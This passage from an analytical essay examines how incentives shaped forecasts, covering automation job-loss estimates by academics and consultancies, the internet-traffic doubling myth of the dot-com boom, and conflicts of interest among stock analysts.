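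Frey and Osborne tested their algorithm by training it on half of their labels and having it predict the other half. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This showed that they had labeled occupations consistently, but the test could not check whether the labels were correct, because nobody yet knew which of the jobs machines could do.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not try to forecast total employment or count the jobs that the technology might create. But readers who took 47 percent as a prediction of job losses were not entirely to blame, because the paper also describes most transport workers and the bulk of office support workers as "likely to be substituted by computer capital".

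The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, commissioned a different count of the jobs at risk of automation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers reported their own tasks to estimate which tasks went with a high or low probability of automation in Frey and Osborne's results, then scored each worker individually. Only 9 percent of American workers had a probability of 70 percent or more.

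Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, so they counted all of them as high-risk. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of these clerks had jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. The share was 4 percent among retail salespeople, whose probability of automation was 92 percent.

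Some of the drop from 47 to 9 percent may be a statistical artifact. Suppose five workers truly have a 90 percent risk and five have a 30 percent risk, so half are above the cut-off for high risk. If the survey data don't distinguish the two groups, the model will give all ten a score near the average of 60 percent, and none will count as high risk. Arntz and colleagues did find that scores moved toward the middle. They also relied on Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so if the Oxford group underestimated what machines can do, the 9 percent estimate is too low as well.

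Raphaela Hyee of the OECD reports that a later OECD estimate, also based on tasks, put 14 percent of jobs at high risk across countries and 10 percent in the United States. Even the choice of job title can change an estimate. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, some estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks cite three million drivers, but that group includes people who drive delivery vans and sell goods, and only 1.7 million drive heavy trucks.

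### The consultancies' numbers

The McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, also counted tasks. It estimated that existing technology could fully automate only about 5 percent of occupations, but could automate about 30 percent of the activities in 60 percent of occupations. It expected automation to displace about 400 million workers, 15 percent of the world's workforce, between 2016 and 2030. That was the midpoint of a range from almost nothing to 30 percent, depending on how quickly employers adopted the technology. The institute takes no commissions, so no client could have asked for a particular answer, but the McKinsey partners who fund it also sell advice on automation.

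Journalists emphasized the top of the range. Futurism's *McKinsey Finds Automation Could Eradicate a Third of America's Workforce by 2030* stated below its headline that 800 million jobs could be lost worldwide. The article's text says that as many as 375 million people might have to change jobs or learn new skills, a much milder outcome than the headline suggests.

PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, estimated in its *UK Economic Outlook* of March 2017 that 30 percent of British jobs and 38 percent of American ones could be at high risk by the early 2030s. It added that the net effect on employment was unclear. PwC used the same survey of workers as Arntz and colleagues but a different algorithm. Deloitte worked with Frey and Osborne on *Agiletown* (2014), which put 35 percent of British jobs at high risk over the next two decades. A year later, in *From Brawn to Brains*, Deloitte credited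 technology with helping to create nearly 3.5 million higher-skilled British jobs while contributing to the loss of more than 800,000 lower-skilled ones. Like the Metra Martech studies of robots, that comparison needs an estimate of how many of the new jobs would have existed anyway.

Gartner's forecasts varied the most. In October 2014, its research director, Peter Sondergaard, predicted at the firm's conference that software, robots and smart machines would take over one in three jobs by 2025 (Barajas, 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). Three years later, the firm forecast a net gain in jobs.

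| Forecast | Headline number | Horizon | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47% of US jobs | Perhaps one or two decades | Everyone in occupations that machines could probably do |
| Gartner, 2014, reported by Barajas | One in three jobs | 2025 | Jobs taken over by machines and software |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | 9% of US jobs | None of their own | Workers whose own tasks machines could probably do |
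| PwC, 2017 | 38% of US jobs | Early 2030s | Workers whose own tasks machines could probably do |
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2017 | 400 million workers | 2030 | Workers displaced, before counting new jobs |
| Gartner, 2017 | Net gain of 0.5 million jobs | 2020 | Jobs created by AI minus jobs eliminated by it |

### What happened

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares the organization's estimate that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk with employment in 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment rose in nearly all of them, partly because they were recovering from the financial crisis. Countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than others, but employment grew by an average of only 6 percent in the riskier half of occupations, compared with 18 percent in the safer half.

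The OECD concluded that its estimates had been good predictors, which was true on average. But food preparation assistants, the occupation it had rated most at risk, grew faster than any other except computing professionals. Slow growth in the riskier half of occupations also does not prove that machines were the cause, since those occupations could have been shrinking for other reasons.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics looked for a general acceleration of job losses in the United States and found little support for one. It compared employment growth before and after 2008, over about a decade each, in the occupations that writers on automation most often cite as threatened. Frey and Osborne have argued that the bureau's projections lag behind technology. That objection has some force against its forecasts to 2029, but much less against its counts of past employment.

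Frey and Osborne's horizon extends to 2033 and McKinsey's to 2030, so neither forecast can be proved wrong yet. Gartner's forecast was for 2025, and at the end of that year American employers had well over 15 million more people on their payrolls than when Sondergaard spoke. This does not refute the forecast by itself, because machines could have taken a third of the old jobs while other work replaced them. But a loss on that scale would have emptied whole occupations, and in the OECD's data the occupation that shrank most lost 13.5 percent of its jobs in seven years.

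Gartner's 2017 forecast is almost impossible to check. The pandemic disrupted employment everywhere in 2020, and even in a normal year nobody could detect a net gain of half a million jobs among more than three billion workers. Gartner also predicted that in 2021 AI would generate $2.9 trillion in business value and save 6.2 billion hours of work, equal to about three million full-time jobs. If all the value came from the time saved, each hour would have been worth about $470. Most of the value therefore had to come from something else, which Gartner did not identify in its release.

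### Forecasts about AI

The World Economic Forum gets most of its money from large companies, including consultancies and AI developers. Every two years or so, it asks employers which kinds of jobs they expect to add or cut. Allwork.Space (2024) reported the Forum's forecast that the world would gain 69 million jobs and lose 83 million by 2027, a net loss of 14 million. The Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecast that the world would gain 170 million jobs and lose 92 million by 2030, a net gain of 78 million.

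Very little of that 78 million gain comes from AI. Employers expected AI and information processing to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million, a net gain of 2 million, and they expected robots to cause a net loss of 5 million. Farm work alone accounted for 35 million extra jobs, which the Forum attributed mainly to the shift to a greener economy. The overall gain is therefore weak evidence that AI is harmless to employment.

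The Forum reached its totals by applying the growth that employers expected in each kind of job to the number of people who do that job worldwide. More than 200 million people work on farms, so an expected increase of about 17 percent becomes 35 million jobs. But most farmworkers do not work for the sort of company that answers the Forum's questionnaires. The Forum warned that its data cover occupations with 1.18 billion workers and that readers should not treat the conclusions as comprehensive.

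A net total also hides who gains and who loses. If a bank in Chicago dismisses 100 clerks while farms in Kenya hire 150 people, the world has gained 50 jobs, but the clerks are no better off. The Forum expected the largest losses in clerical work and large gains in delivery driving and construction, which a dismissed secretary may not want or be able to do. Its total also included 9 million net new jobs that came from growth in the working-age population. Those jobs do not make work easier to find if the number of people looking for it has grown as fast.

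One of the Forum's reassurances does not follow from its evidence. Employers said that people working alone did 47 percent of tasks, and expected this to fall to about a third by 2030, mostly because of automation. The Forum pointed out that these are shares, and that the total amount of work might grow. It concluded that any worry about people "running out of things to do" would be misplaced. But the figures don't measure the total, so they can neither confirm the worry nor show that it is misplaced.

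Employers' expectations also change quickly. In the 2023 edition, graphic designers were a moderately growing occupation. Two years later they were just outside the ten fastest-declining, and the World Economic Forum suggested that generative AI might be the reason. In January 2026 the Forum described business as still divided about AI and offered four scenarios for jobs in 2030 (World Economic Forum, 2026). Scenarios are a reasonable way to plan under that much uncertainty, but if they have no probabilities attached, one of the four is likely to look right whatever happens.

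The Forum also publishes articles by its corporate partners. Shapero (2026), in *AI has already added 1.3 million new jobs, according to LinkedIn data*, wrote that AI had created jobs rather than eliminating them, although global hiring was 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level. Dan Shapero is the chief operating officer of LinkedIn, which sells recruitment services and online courses and belongs to Microsoft, a major seller of AI. His article recommends training staff in AI skills. The figure of 1.3 million new roles may be accurate, but it does not show how many jobs AI has removed.

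In *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023), McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and that AI and other existing technology could in principle automate activities that take up 60 to 70 percent of employees' time. PwC's 2025 *AI Jobs Barometer* was more reassuring about jobs. It reported that employment was growing even in most of the occupations highly exposed to AI, and that workers with AI skills earned 56 percent more than others in the same occupation. But people who learn AI skills early may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as ambition or employer, so an average worker who takes a course may not get the same raise.

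The OECD, which sells no AI services, had become less confident by then. Andrew Green, one of its economists, wrote in 2023 that advances in AI "may unsettle the established narrative" about job losses from automation. What PwC sells may not explain why it was more optimistic than Green, because the OECD had no product to sell in 2016 either, when it published the lowest estimate of American jobs at risk in the table above.

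### Scaring clients and soothing them

*Don't believe the hype*, by the historian Weatherburn (2017), repeats Gavin Kelly's observation that professional services firms gain from exaggerating change at work, because they describe futures that apparently only they can see. Kelly suspected think tanks and academics too, since think tanks compete for attention and academics have to show that their research has an impact. Weatherburn advised readers to take alarming projections "with a pinch of salt", but he was writing for a think tank and so had some reason to make a striking argument himself.

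Others have complained that the firms are too cheerful. Ferguson, a journalist at a telecommunications news site, wrote that Gartner was trying to counter fears about AI and jobs. The headline of his article, *AI Will Create 2.3 Million Jobs by 2020* (Ferguson, 2017), gives only the jobs created, and the 1.8 million losses appear in the text. Horses for Sources, the blog of a rival analyst firm, called Gartner's new forecast "a complete 180-degree flip" from its 2014 forecast. The rival stood to gain from embarrassing Gartner, but anyone can check the claim by comparing the two forecasts.

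The 2014 forecast covered every kind of software and robot, while the 2017 one covered only AI, which may explain part of the gap between them. Sicular complained that gloomy forecasters "confuse AI with automation". But Sondergaard expected "smart machines" to take some of the jobs, and Gartner (2016) had defined that term to include AI and machine learning. A third of American jobs would also have been more than 45 million, some 25 times the number that Gartner later expected AI to eliminate worldwide in 2020. Gartner may have learned something in those three years, or the two analysts may simply have disagreed.

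Gartner's commercial advice hardly changed when its forecast went from job losses to job gains. According to Gartner (2014), Sondergaard told technology executives at the conference where he predicted the losses, "You must build talent for the digital organization of 2020 now." Sicular, predicting gains, also told them to act now. This fits the formula for the value of advice, which depends on urgency and hardly at all on the number of jobs in the economy. But Gartner is only one firm, and urgent advice can be correct, since companies that prepared early for AI may well be glad they did.

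The best defense of the consultancies is that forecasts differ because methods do. Frey and Osborne estimated 47 percent and Arntz and colleagues 9 percent for the same country, and neither group had AI services to sell. Since their estimates differ so widely, it is unsafe to infer incentive bias from any consultancy's number. McKinsey's 5 percent is lower than both, but it counts only occupations that machines could take over completely, which is a stricter test.

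The defense is weaker where a firm could choose among methods after seeing the results. PwC and Arntz and colleagues started from the same survey, but PwC estimated that 38 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, while Arntz and colleagues estimated 9 percent. PwC's stated reasons for preferring its own algorithm may be good, since the averaging problem in the lower estimate is real. But a reader cannot tell whether PwC would have looked as hard for problems in a method that gave 38 percent. The firm could have removed most of that doubt by publicly committing to a method before running it.

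## Traffic claims and stock analysts in the internet boom

The most influential claim about the internet in the late 1990s was that its traffic was doubling every 100 days. Because this claim described the present, network engineers could check it against their own records, whereas readers of a consultancy's forecast may have to wait ten years to find out whether the forecast was right.

The claim came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom. UUNET ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance lines that connect local networks. In February 1997 it announced that traffic over its backbone was "almost doubling every quarter", and that it and WorldCom would spend about $300 million on expansion (UUNET, 1997). Later that year the software company Inktomi published a white paper that quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, on a shortage of capacity and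 estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* calls this the first formal mention of the figure. Inktomi also stood to gain if customers expected a shortage, because its software reduced the load on long-distance lines by keeping copies of popular web pages close to their readers.

The figure reached the public in April 1998, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Page 8 attributed it to UUNET, which "estimates that Internet traffic doubles every 100 days," but page 2 stated it as fact without naming the company: "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days." The Associated Press then reported the doubling as something "the government said". Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for the figure in publications by both the Commerce Department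 and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telephone regulator. Anyone who saw it in both could have thought that two agencies had confirmed it.

The department's two endnotes on internet traffic, 6 and 27, both cite the Inktomi white paper. Endnote 6 names UUNET as the origin of the data and defines traffic as the total number of bits crossing the network, a detail that became important once WorldCom had to explain itself. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003), a blog post, mistakenly traces the claim to a telephone interview with John Osborn of J.D. Power, a firm that surveys car buyers. The department cites that interview in endnote 88 to support a projection of car sales in 2000.

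### What doubling every 100 days would mean

If something doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*)

With *d* = 100, one year gives 2^3.65, or about 12.5. Three years give about 2,000.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, and his colleague Kerry Coffman tried to find out how much traffic there really was. The backbone companies published almost nothing, so the two estimated it from fragments. *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1999) begins with home users. About 20 million American accounts were online for some 25 hours a month each and received about 5,000 bits a second while connected, for a total of roughly 1,000 terabytes a month (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). Offices had more computers than homes, so total traffic had to be at least twice as large. Coffman and Odlyzko then checked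 this estimate against traffic at the public exchange points where networks met, which was about 1,200 terabytes a month and had been doubling yearly.

Odlyzko's table in *Internet growth myths* extends the estimates to 2000. The right-hand column below starts from his 1997 figure and applies the 100-day rule.

| December | Odlyzko's estimate for US backbones, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
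|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 2,500 to 4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | 31,000 to 50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | 390,000 to 630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | 4.9 million to 7.9 million |

By Odlyzko's estimates, traffic grew eightfold or ninefold in three years, while the rule would have made it grow about 2,000-fold. He described everything after 1994 as extrapolation from limited evidence, and his ranges allow for growth of anywhere from fivefold to fourteenfold. But the rule would have put traffic at more than 200 times his estimate by the end of 2000, and no plausible error in his method is that large.

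Odlyzko also showed that readers could reject the claim without his data. At the end of 1994, the backbone, which the government still ran and measured carefully, carried about 15 terabytes a month. If traffic had doubled every three months from then until the end of 2000, each of the 150 million American users would have been moving about 5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems that could handle only 28,000.

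The claim had once been true. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, as web browsers and flat monthly fees brought the public online, and that growth slowed to about 100 percent in 1997. Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996. In the spring of 1998, the Commerce Department was repeating a growth rate that had ended more than a year earlier.

Odlyzko had interests of his own, since his employer, AT&T, competed with WorldCom and made most of its money from voice calls. Slower internet growth was reassuring news for a telephone company. But AT&T's own internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year, so his results embarrassed AT&T's salespeople as well as WorldCom's. Odlyzko reports in *Internet growth* that J.P. Morgan, an investment bank, and McKinsey also jointly concluded that traffic was growing by close to 100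 percent a year. Their conclusion was not fully independent, because they drew partly on his work, but J.P. Morgan had more to gain from a larger number.

### Traffic or capacity

WorldCom officials defended the figure in 2002 by telling Dreazen that it had always referred to the total capacity of the company's backbone, which grew very fast as orders came in from internet service providers. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and by then a senior vice president at WorldCom, conceded that traffic had never grown anywhere near 1,000 percent a year, but called the figure "an honest characterization" of the demand the company was seeing. People familiar with the company told Dreazen that UUNET had routinely counted capacity as traffic.

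Odlyzko came to accept much of this defense. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, he concluded that between 1997 and 2001 O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's internet business, were mostly talking about capacity, and only about UUNET's. Reporters and the public took them to mean traffic on the entire internet. At a conference in 1998, Sidgmore said fairly plainly that UUNET was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When the telecommunications researcher Bob Lucky then asked him about traffic, Sidgmore replied about capacity, and neither man seems to have noticed the mismatch. Jessica Yu, another member of the list, instead remembered the statement as describing UUNET's own traffic over a limited period.

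For a while the claim was nearly true of capacity. Engineers measure a backbone in OC-12 miles, where one OC-12 mile is a mile of line that can carry 622 million bits a second. UUNET's maps show 5,281 OC-12 miles in its American backbone in mid-1997 and 38,485 in mid-1998, a sevenfold increase, or a doubling about every 127 days. In March 2001 the company claimed on its website to have enough OC-12 miles to circle the earth ten times, which is about 250,000. Reaching that figure from 38,485 in two and a half years requires doubling only about once every eleven months. People kept quoting the fast rate after growth in both capacity and traffic had slowed.

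The defense also doesn't cover everything that UUNET's people said. The company's 1997 announcement was about traffic. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told The Washington Post that "Internet usage has doubled every three months" over the past five years. That was wrong, and the claim was not limited to UUNET. By Odlyzko's account, O'Dell, the company's chief scientist, thought at about that time that traffic was doubling once a year, which was correct, and that capacity had to double every four months. UUNET also told customers in a leaflet that "demand for network capacity" was growing 1,000 percent a year, which could refer to either traffic or capacity.

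It is hard to establish whether this was shading. WorldCom spent heavily on its network, which is consistent with believing its own figure. It also had a reason not to spread the claim, which attracted competitors. More than a dozen companies built national networks, and their surplus lines pushed bandwidth prices down by an average of 65 percent in each of the two years before Dreazen wrote. But WorldCom's share price benefited from the misunderstanding while it lasted, and its executives had many chances to correct it. On the available evidence, I would not call Boyne's statement an honest slip, but no one could prove it was a lie.

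### What investors took from the claim

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every few months implied that investors could not lose money by building too much. James Crowe, the head of Level 3 Communications, which was building a national fiber-optic network, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He took this as proof that the supply of fiber in the United States could not meet demand within the next few years. Jack Grubman, a telecommunications analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, had recommended Level 3 in April 1998, the month of the Commerce Department's report. He compared bandwidth to an attic, which people would fill however much space there was.

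Internet traffic did not fill the new fiber networks in time. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies spent $35 billion on communications networks in the two years before June 2001, and that only 5 percent of the fiber in the ground was active. Dreazen later gave a figure of 2.7 percent. Both figures somewhat exaggerate the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than the fiber, and it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. But most of the long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy, and although Level 3 survived, its share price fell more than 95 percent.

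People with little to gain repeated the claim too. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange, a membership organization where networks swap traffic, said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". Odlyzko checked the exchange's website and found a doubling time of about 180 to 230 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. Two years later he told Dreazen that the markets had swallowed the story "lock, stock and barrel".

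Many of the people who knew the traffic claim was false kept quiet. Odlyzko asked the network engineers on the mailing list what they had believed at the time and summarized their answers in a second message. Those who had joined small companies late in the boom had often taken the claim seriously because their own traffic was growing very fast. Veterans at large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that it was false, because they could see the traffic UUNET exchanged with them and heard from suppliers how much equipment the company was buying.

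They gave several reasons for their silence. Some did not want to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, a large backbone company, decided that contradicting the claim would make Genuity look as if it was losing customers. Others found the claim useful in fights over budgets, because nobody examines an expansion plan closely if demand is about to grow tenfold. At the end of 2000, Odlyzko persuaded the managers of AT&T's internet division that internet traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so its market share was rising, but many at the meeting seemed disappointed. The belief that they were falling behind had helped them get money from the corporation.

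"Few people were lying," Odlyzko wrote, "but many had incentives to maintain delusions" at the top of their companies. Without anyone arranging it, investors heard from the people who gained by speaking, while each of the others had a small private reason to stay quiet.

### Why banks wanted cheerful analysts

Grubman's employer had a more direct interest in Level 3 and companies like it. When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering, it hires an investment bank as its underwriter to price and sell them. In the 1990s American banks usually kept about 7 percent of what a mid-sized company raised, or $4.2 million on a $60 million offering. The same banks employed analysts who advised investors on which shares to buy.

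Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), describe how banks' stock research became entangled with their underwriting business. About three quarters of the executives who had taken companies public told researchers that the bank's analyst, or the quality of its research department, had been a key factor in choosing an underwriter. Analysts who helped bring in underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of other analysts. An internal Morgan Stanley memo proposed a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

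Analysts also had a reason to be accurate. Each year the magazine Institutional Investor asked money managers to rank them, and a high rank raised their pay. The managers judged them on stock picking and earnings forecasts, but also on written reports and general service.

Michaely and Womack collected the recommendations that analysts issued on 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991, covering the following year. They found 214 new "buy" recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. For each one, they compared the share's return with the returns of companies of similar size.

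| Average return relative to companies of similar size | Underwriter's own analyst | Analyst at another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Twelve months after it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The first row suggests that underwriters' analysts recommended a client's shares when the price was falling. Over the following year, their picks did 18.4 percentage points worse than those of outsiders. The sample is small, with a rough margin of error from about 3 to 34 points, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

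Underwriters' picks did worse than other banks' picks, even though underwriters had examined their clients' books before the stock sale and might have known more about them. To check whether underwriters were just worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other banks' clients. Fourteen banks had made both kinds, and for twelve of them the other banks' clients did better afterward. If a bank's role made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a hundred times.

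Two other explanations are harder to rule out. A company may hire the bank that thinks most highly of it, in which case the analyst was optimistic before any money was at stake. Or analysts who have spent months preparing a sale may grow attached to the company and discount bad news, just as agents on a flat fee favored their own side in the experiment by Moore and colleagues. Incentives contribute to both, but paying analysts differently would not remove either.

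Earlier research had been more favorable to the banks. Michaely and Womack cite a 1995 study by Dugar and Nathan, who found that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about earnings than other analysts but, on average, just as accurate.

### Optimism and promotion

A useful opinion can earn an analyst a job at a more prestigious brokerage house, as well as salary and bonus. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed the earnings forecasts and employers of about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Because they had no data on pay, they looked at which analysts moved between the prestigious houses, such as Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, and the rest.

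Extremely accurate analysts were about 52 percent more likely than others to move up to a prestigious brokerage house, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62 percent more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who mostly forecast higher earnings than their peers did were 90 percent more likely to move up. These percentages are relative, so if 3 in 100 other analysts moved up in a given period, nearly 6 in 100 optimistic ones would have.

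Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, for analysts who covered their own employer's underwriting clients. Accuracy also mattered less between 1996 and 2000 than in the decade before. Hong and Kubik could not rule out that optimistic analysts were better at something the study did not measure, such as dealing with clients. But that skill would have to matter most when analysts covered underwriting clients and during a boom, and promoting shares fits that description best.

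Promotions on these terms are a form of selection, so they can tilt the research that investors see even if every analyst is sincere.

### Did investors see through it?

Analysts' bias does little damage if all investors correct for it. Michaely and Womack's table contains some evidence that investors did, since share prices rose by 2.7 percent when an underwriter's analyst recommended the stock and by 4.4 percent when an outside analyst did. But that 1.7-point gap is small enough to be chance, and it is less than a tenth of the gap that had opened a year later.

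Anup Agrawal and Mark Chen concluded in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (2008) that conflicted analysts could not systematically mislead investors. They measured the size of an analyst's conflict by how much of the brokerage's revenue came from investment banking and how much from trading commissions. Analysts with larger conflicts made more favorable recommendations, and the effect of investment banking was especially strong in the bubble of the late 1990s. But even during the bubble, prices and trading volumes responded to upgrades and downgrades as if investors knew about the conflicts and allowed for them. The shares' performance over the next year was unrelated to the size of the conflict.

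The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Michaely and Womack studied newly public companies, which outsiders know little about, while Agrawal and Chen studied companies of all ages. Underwriters may be able to mislead people about newly public companies but not about companies in general.

A market price also reflects trades by very different investors. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar, in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), separated large trades on the New York Stock Exchange from small ones. Large traders bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold", and they discounted recommendations even more when the analyst's employer was the underwriter. Small traders took the recommendations literally. If large traders set the price, Agrawal and Chen's result could hold for the market as a whole while households lost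 money on the advice.

### Blodget and Grubman

In December 1998 Henry Blodget, an analyst at a smaller bank, predicted that shares in the online bookseller Amazon, then at about $240, would reach $400 within a year. They reached it within a month. Merrill Lynch's own internet analyst, Jonathan Cohen, had thought them worth about $50. Cohen left, and Merrill hired Blodget. Hong and Kubik use the episode as an example of what the labor market for analysts rewarded, and add that Merrill assigned Blodget to cover Microsoft, a coveted job, even after the shares he had championed collapsed.

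Cohen's valuation looks sensible in hindsight, but a client who followed it in December 1998 would have missed a large gain. Banks had some honest reasons to think that Blodget understood the market better.

In April 2002 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, released internal emails from Merrill Lynch. Henry Blodget, the firm's leading internet analyst, had privately called InfoSpace, an internet company, a "powder keg" and a "piece of junk" while Merrill rated its shares highly. Spitzer also found that Merrill's internet analysts had not published a single sell recommendation in more than two years. Merrill argued that he had taken the emails out of context, and paid $100 million to settle the case.

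The emails allow an unusually clear comparison of public and private statements. An analyst might recommend shares in a bad company because the price is low enough, but "powder keg" refers to the shares themselves. The emails are therefore better evidence of deliberate shading than any number of failed forecasts.

Grubman had criticized AT&T for years before he upgraded its shares to a "buy" in November 1999. Sanford Weill, who ran Salomon's parent company, Citigroup, and sat on AT&T's board, had asked him to take a fresh look at the company. A few months later Salomon earned tens of millions of dollars underwriting the public offering of AT&T's wireless business, then the largest in American history. Grubman had also asked Weill to help get his twins into a sought-after nursery school in Manhattan, to which Citigroup pledged $1 million. He wrote in a private email that the school was the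 reason for the upgrade, but later said he had made the story up to impress a friend.

Even with the emails, nobody can be sure why he upgraded the stock. It might have been a favor to the bank's business, a favor to his boss, or a real change of mind that happened to suit everyone. In clearer messages from 2001, he complained to colleagues that he had wanted to downgrade some of the bank's telecommunications clients months earlier but that the bankers had resisted.

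### The settlement of 2003

On April 28, 2003, American regulators and state officials announced the Global Settlement with ten large investment banks, including Merrill, Salomon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Without admitting or denying the charges, the banks paid about $1.4 billion, including more than $400 million to buy independent research for their customers. Blodget paid $4 million and Grubman $15 million, and both accepted permanent bans from the securities industry.

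The settlement also separated research from banking. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, and analysts could no longer help pitch for underwriting business or join the tours where companies present their shares to investors. Lawyers had to supervise many conversations between the two departments.

Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, Holds, and Sells*, found that the share of analysts' ratings that were "buy" fell from 74 percent in mid-2000 to 42 percent in mid-2003, while the share that were "sell" rose from 2 percent to 17 percent. The settlement does not explain all of this change. Share prices had collapsed, and a separate rule in 2002 had made firms publish the proportions of their ratings, which made a firm with no "sell" ratings look foolish.

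*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose banks had business ties to a company were no more likely than others to rate it optimistically. Optimistic ratings also became more informative. But analysts with ties were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings, and recommendations as a whole became less informative. The rules separating research from investment banking seem to have reduced excessive optimism more than reluctance to criticize, perhaps because a regulator can ask an analyst to justify a "buy" but can't easily challenge the absence of a "sell".

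The rules also did not address the labor market for analysts. Joanne Horton, George Serafeim and Shan Wu, in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (2017), studied analysts who cover banks and might therefore one day work for a company they write about. For banks that could be future employers, these analysts issued relatively optimistic forecasts early in the year and relatively pessimistic ones later. A bank's managers would like this pattern, because a high forecast supports the share price and a low one just before the results is easy to beat. The analysts did not do this for companies that were unlikely to hire them, which makes temperament a poor explanation. Those who forecast this way were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

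Horton and colleagues found that the pattern grew stronger after the Global Settlement. One reading is that once analysts could no longer earn a share of their employer's underwriting revenue, a better job elsewhere mattered more to them. The study covers only analysts of banks, so it cannot show that conflicts of interest in general moved from pay to careers. It does show that separating research from investment banking inside a firm does not control analysts' hopes for jobs at other firms.

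### The case for conflicted research

The legal scholar James Spindler argued in *Conflict or Credibility* (2006) that research tied to underwriting could be useful, and that regulators were wrong to see it only as corruption. The economic case for such research is that an analyst's opinion spreads quickly to people who have not paid for it, so investors pay for less research than they want. Underwriting fees funded the rest. A bank that takes a company public also knows the company's business unusually well, and has a lasting reputation to lose if it sells bad stock.

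Michaely and Womack's figures give some rough support to the argument that underwriting fees paid for research that would not otherwise have existed. Almost half of their 391 companies, mostly the smallest, received no recommendation at all in the database they used. Another 63 received a "buy" only from their own underwriter, and some of these might have had no coverage without the underwriting tie.

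Investors who relied on the research did not do well, however. Two years after going public, the 63 recommended companies had returned an average of 18 percent less than others of their size, while the companies with no recommendation had returned 2 percent less. The typical company in both groups did much worse than the average, and the typical recommended company did worse than the typical one with no recommendation. The recommended companies may have benefited, since their shares held up for about six months, longer than those of the other group. But Spindler's defense requires the research to have been useful to the investors who read it, as well as to those who paid for it. The best support for that is Agrawal and Chen's evidence that the market as a whole allowed for the bias, since investors who know how far to discount an opinion can still learn from it.

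### Clifford Stoll's mistake

The most notorious forecast about the internet came from a skeptic, the astronomer Clifford Stoll, in a February 1995 Newsweek essay. Stoll had been online for two decades and was famous for tracking down a hacker in the computers of a California laboratory. He doubted that people would shop or read the news over the network and insisted that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. He mocked Nicholas Negroponte, the director of the MIT Media Lab, for predicting that people would soon buy books and newspapers online.

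By 1997 Amazon was selling $148 million worth of books a year, according to the Commerce Department. Negroponte, whose laboratory depended on corporate sponsors, had the greater stake in optimism. He was right about the direction of growth but less reliable about its speed. The department's endnotes record his estimate that a billion people might be online as early as 2000, when the actual number was about 400 million. The department thought 2005 was more likely for a billion, which was about right.

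No one has shown that Stoll owned shares in a telephone company or a newspaper, but he did have a book to sell. *Silicon Snake Oil*, which made the same argument at length, came out that spring. The book gave him a reason to state his doubts boldly in a national magazine, but it is a poor explanation for why he had them. Publishers in 1995 were eager for books that praised the internet, and a famous hacker-hunter could have sold one.

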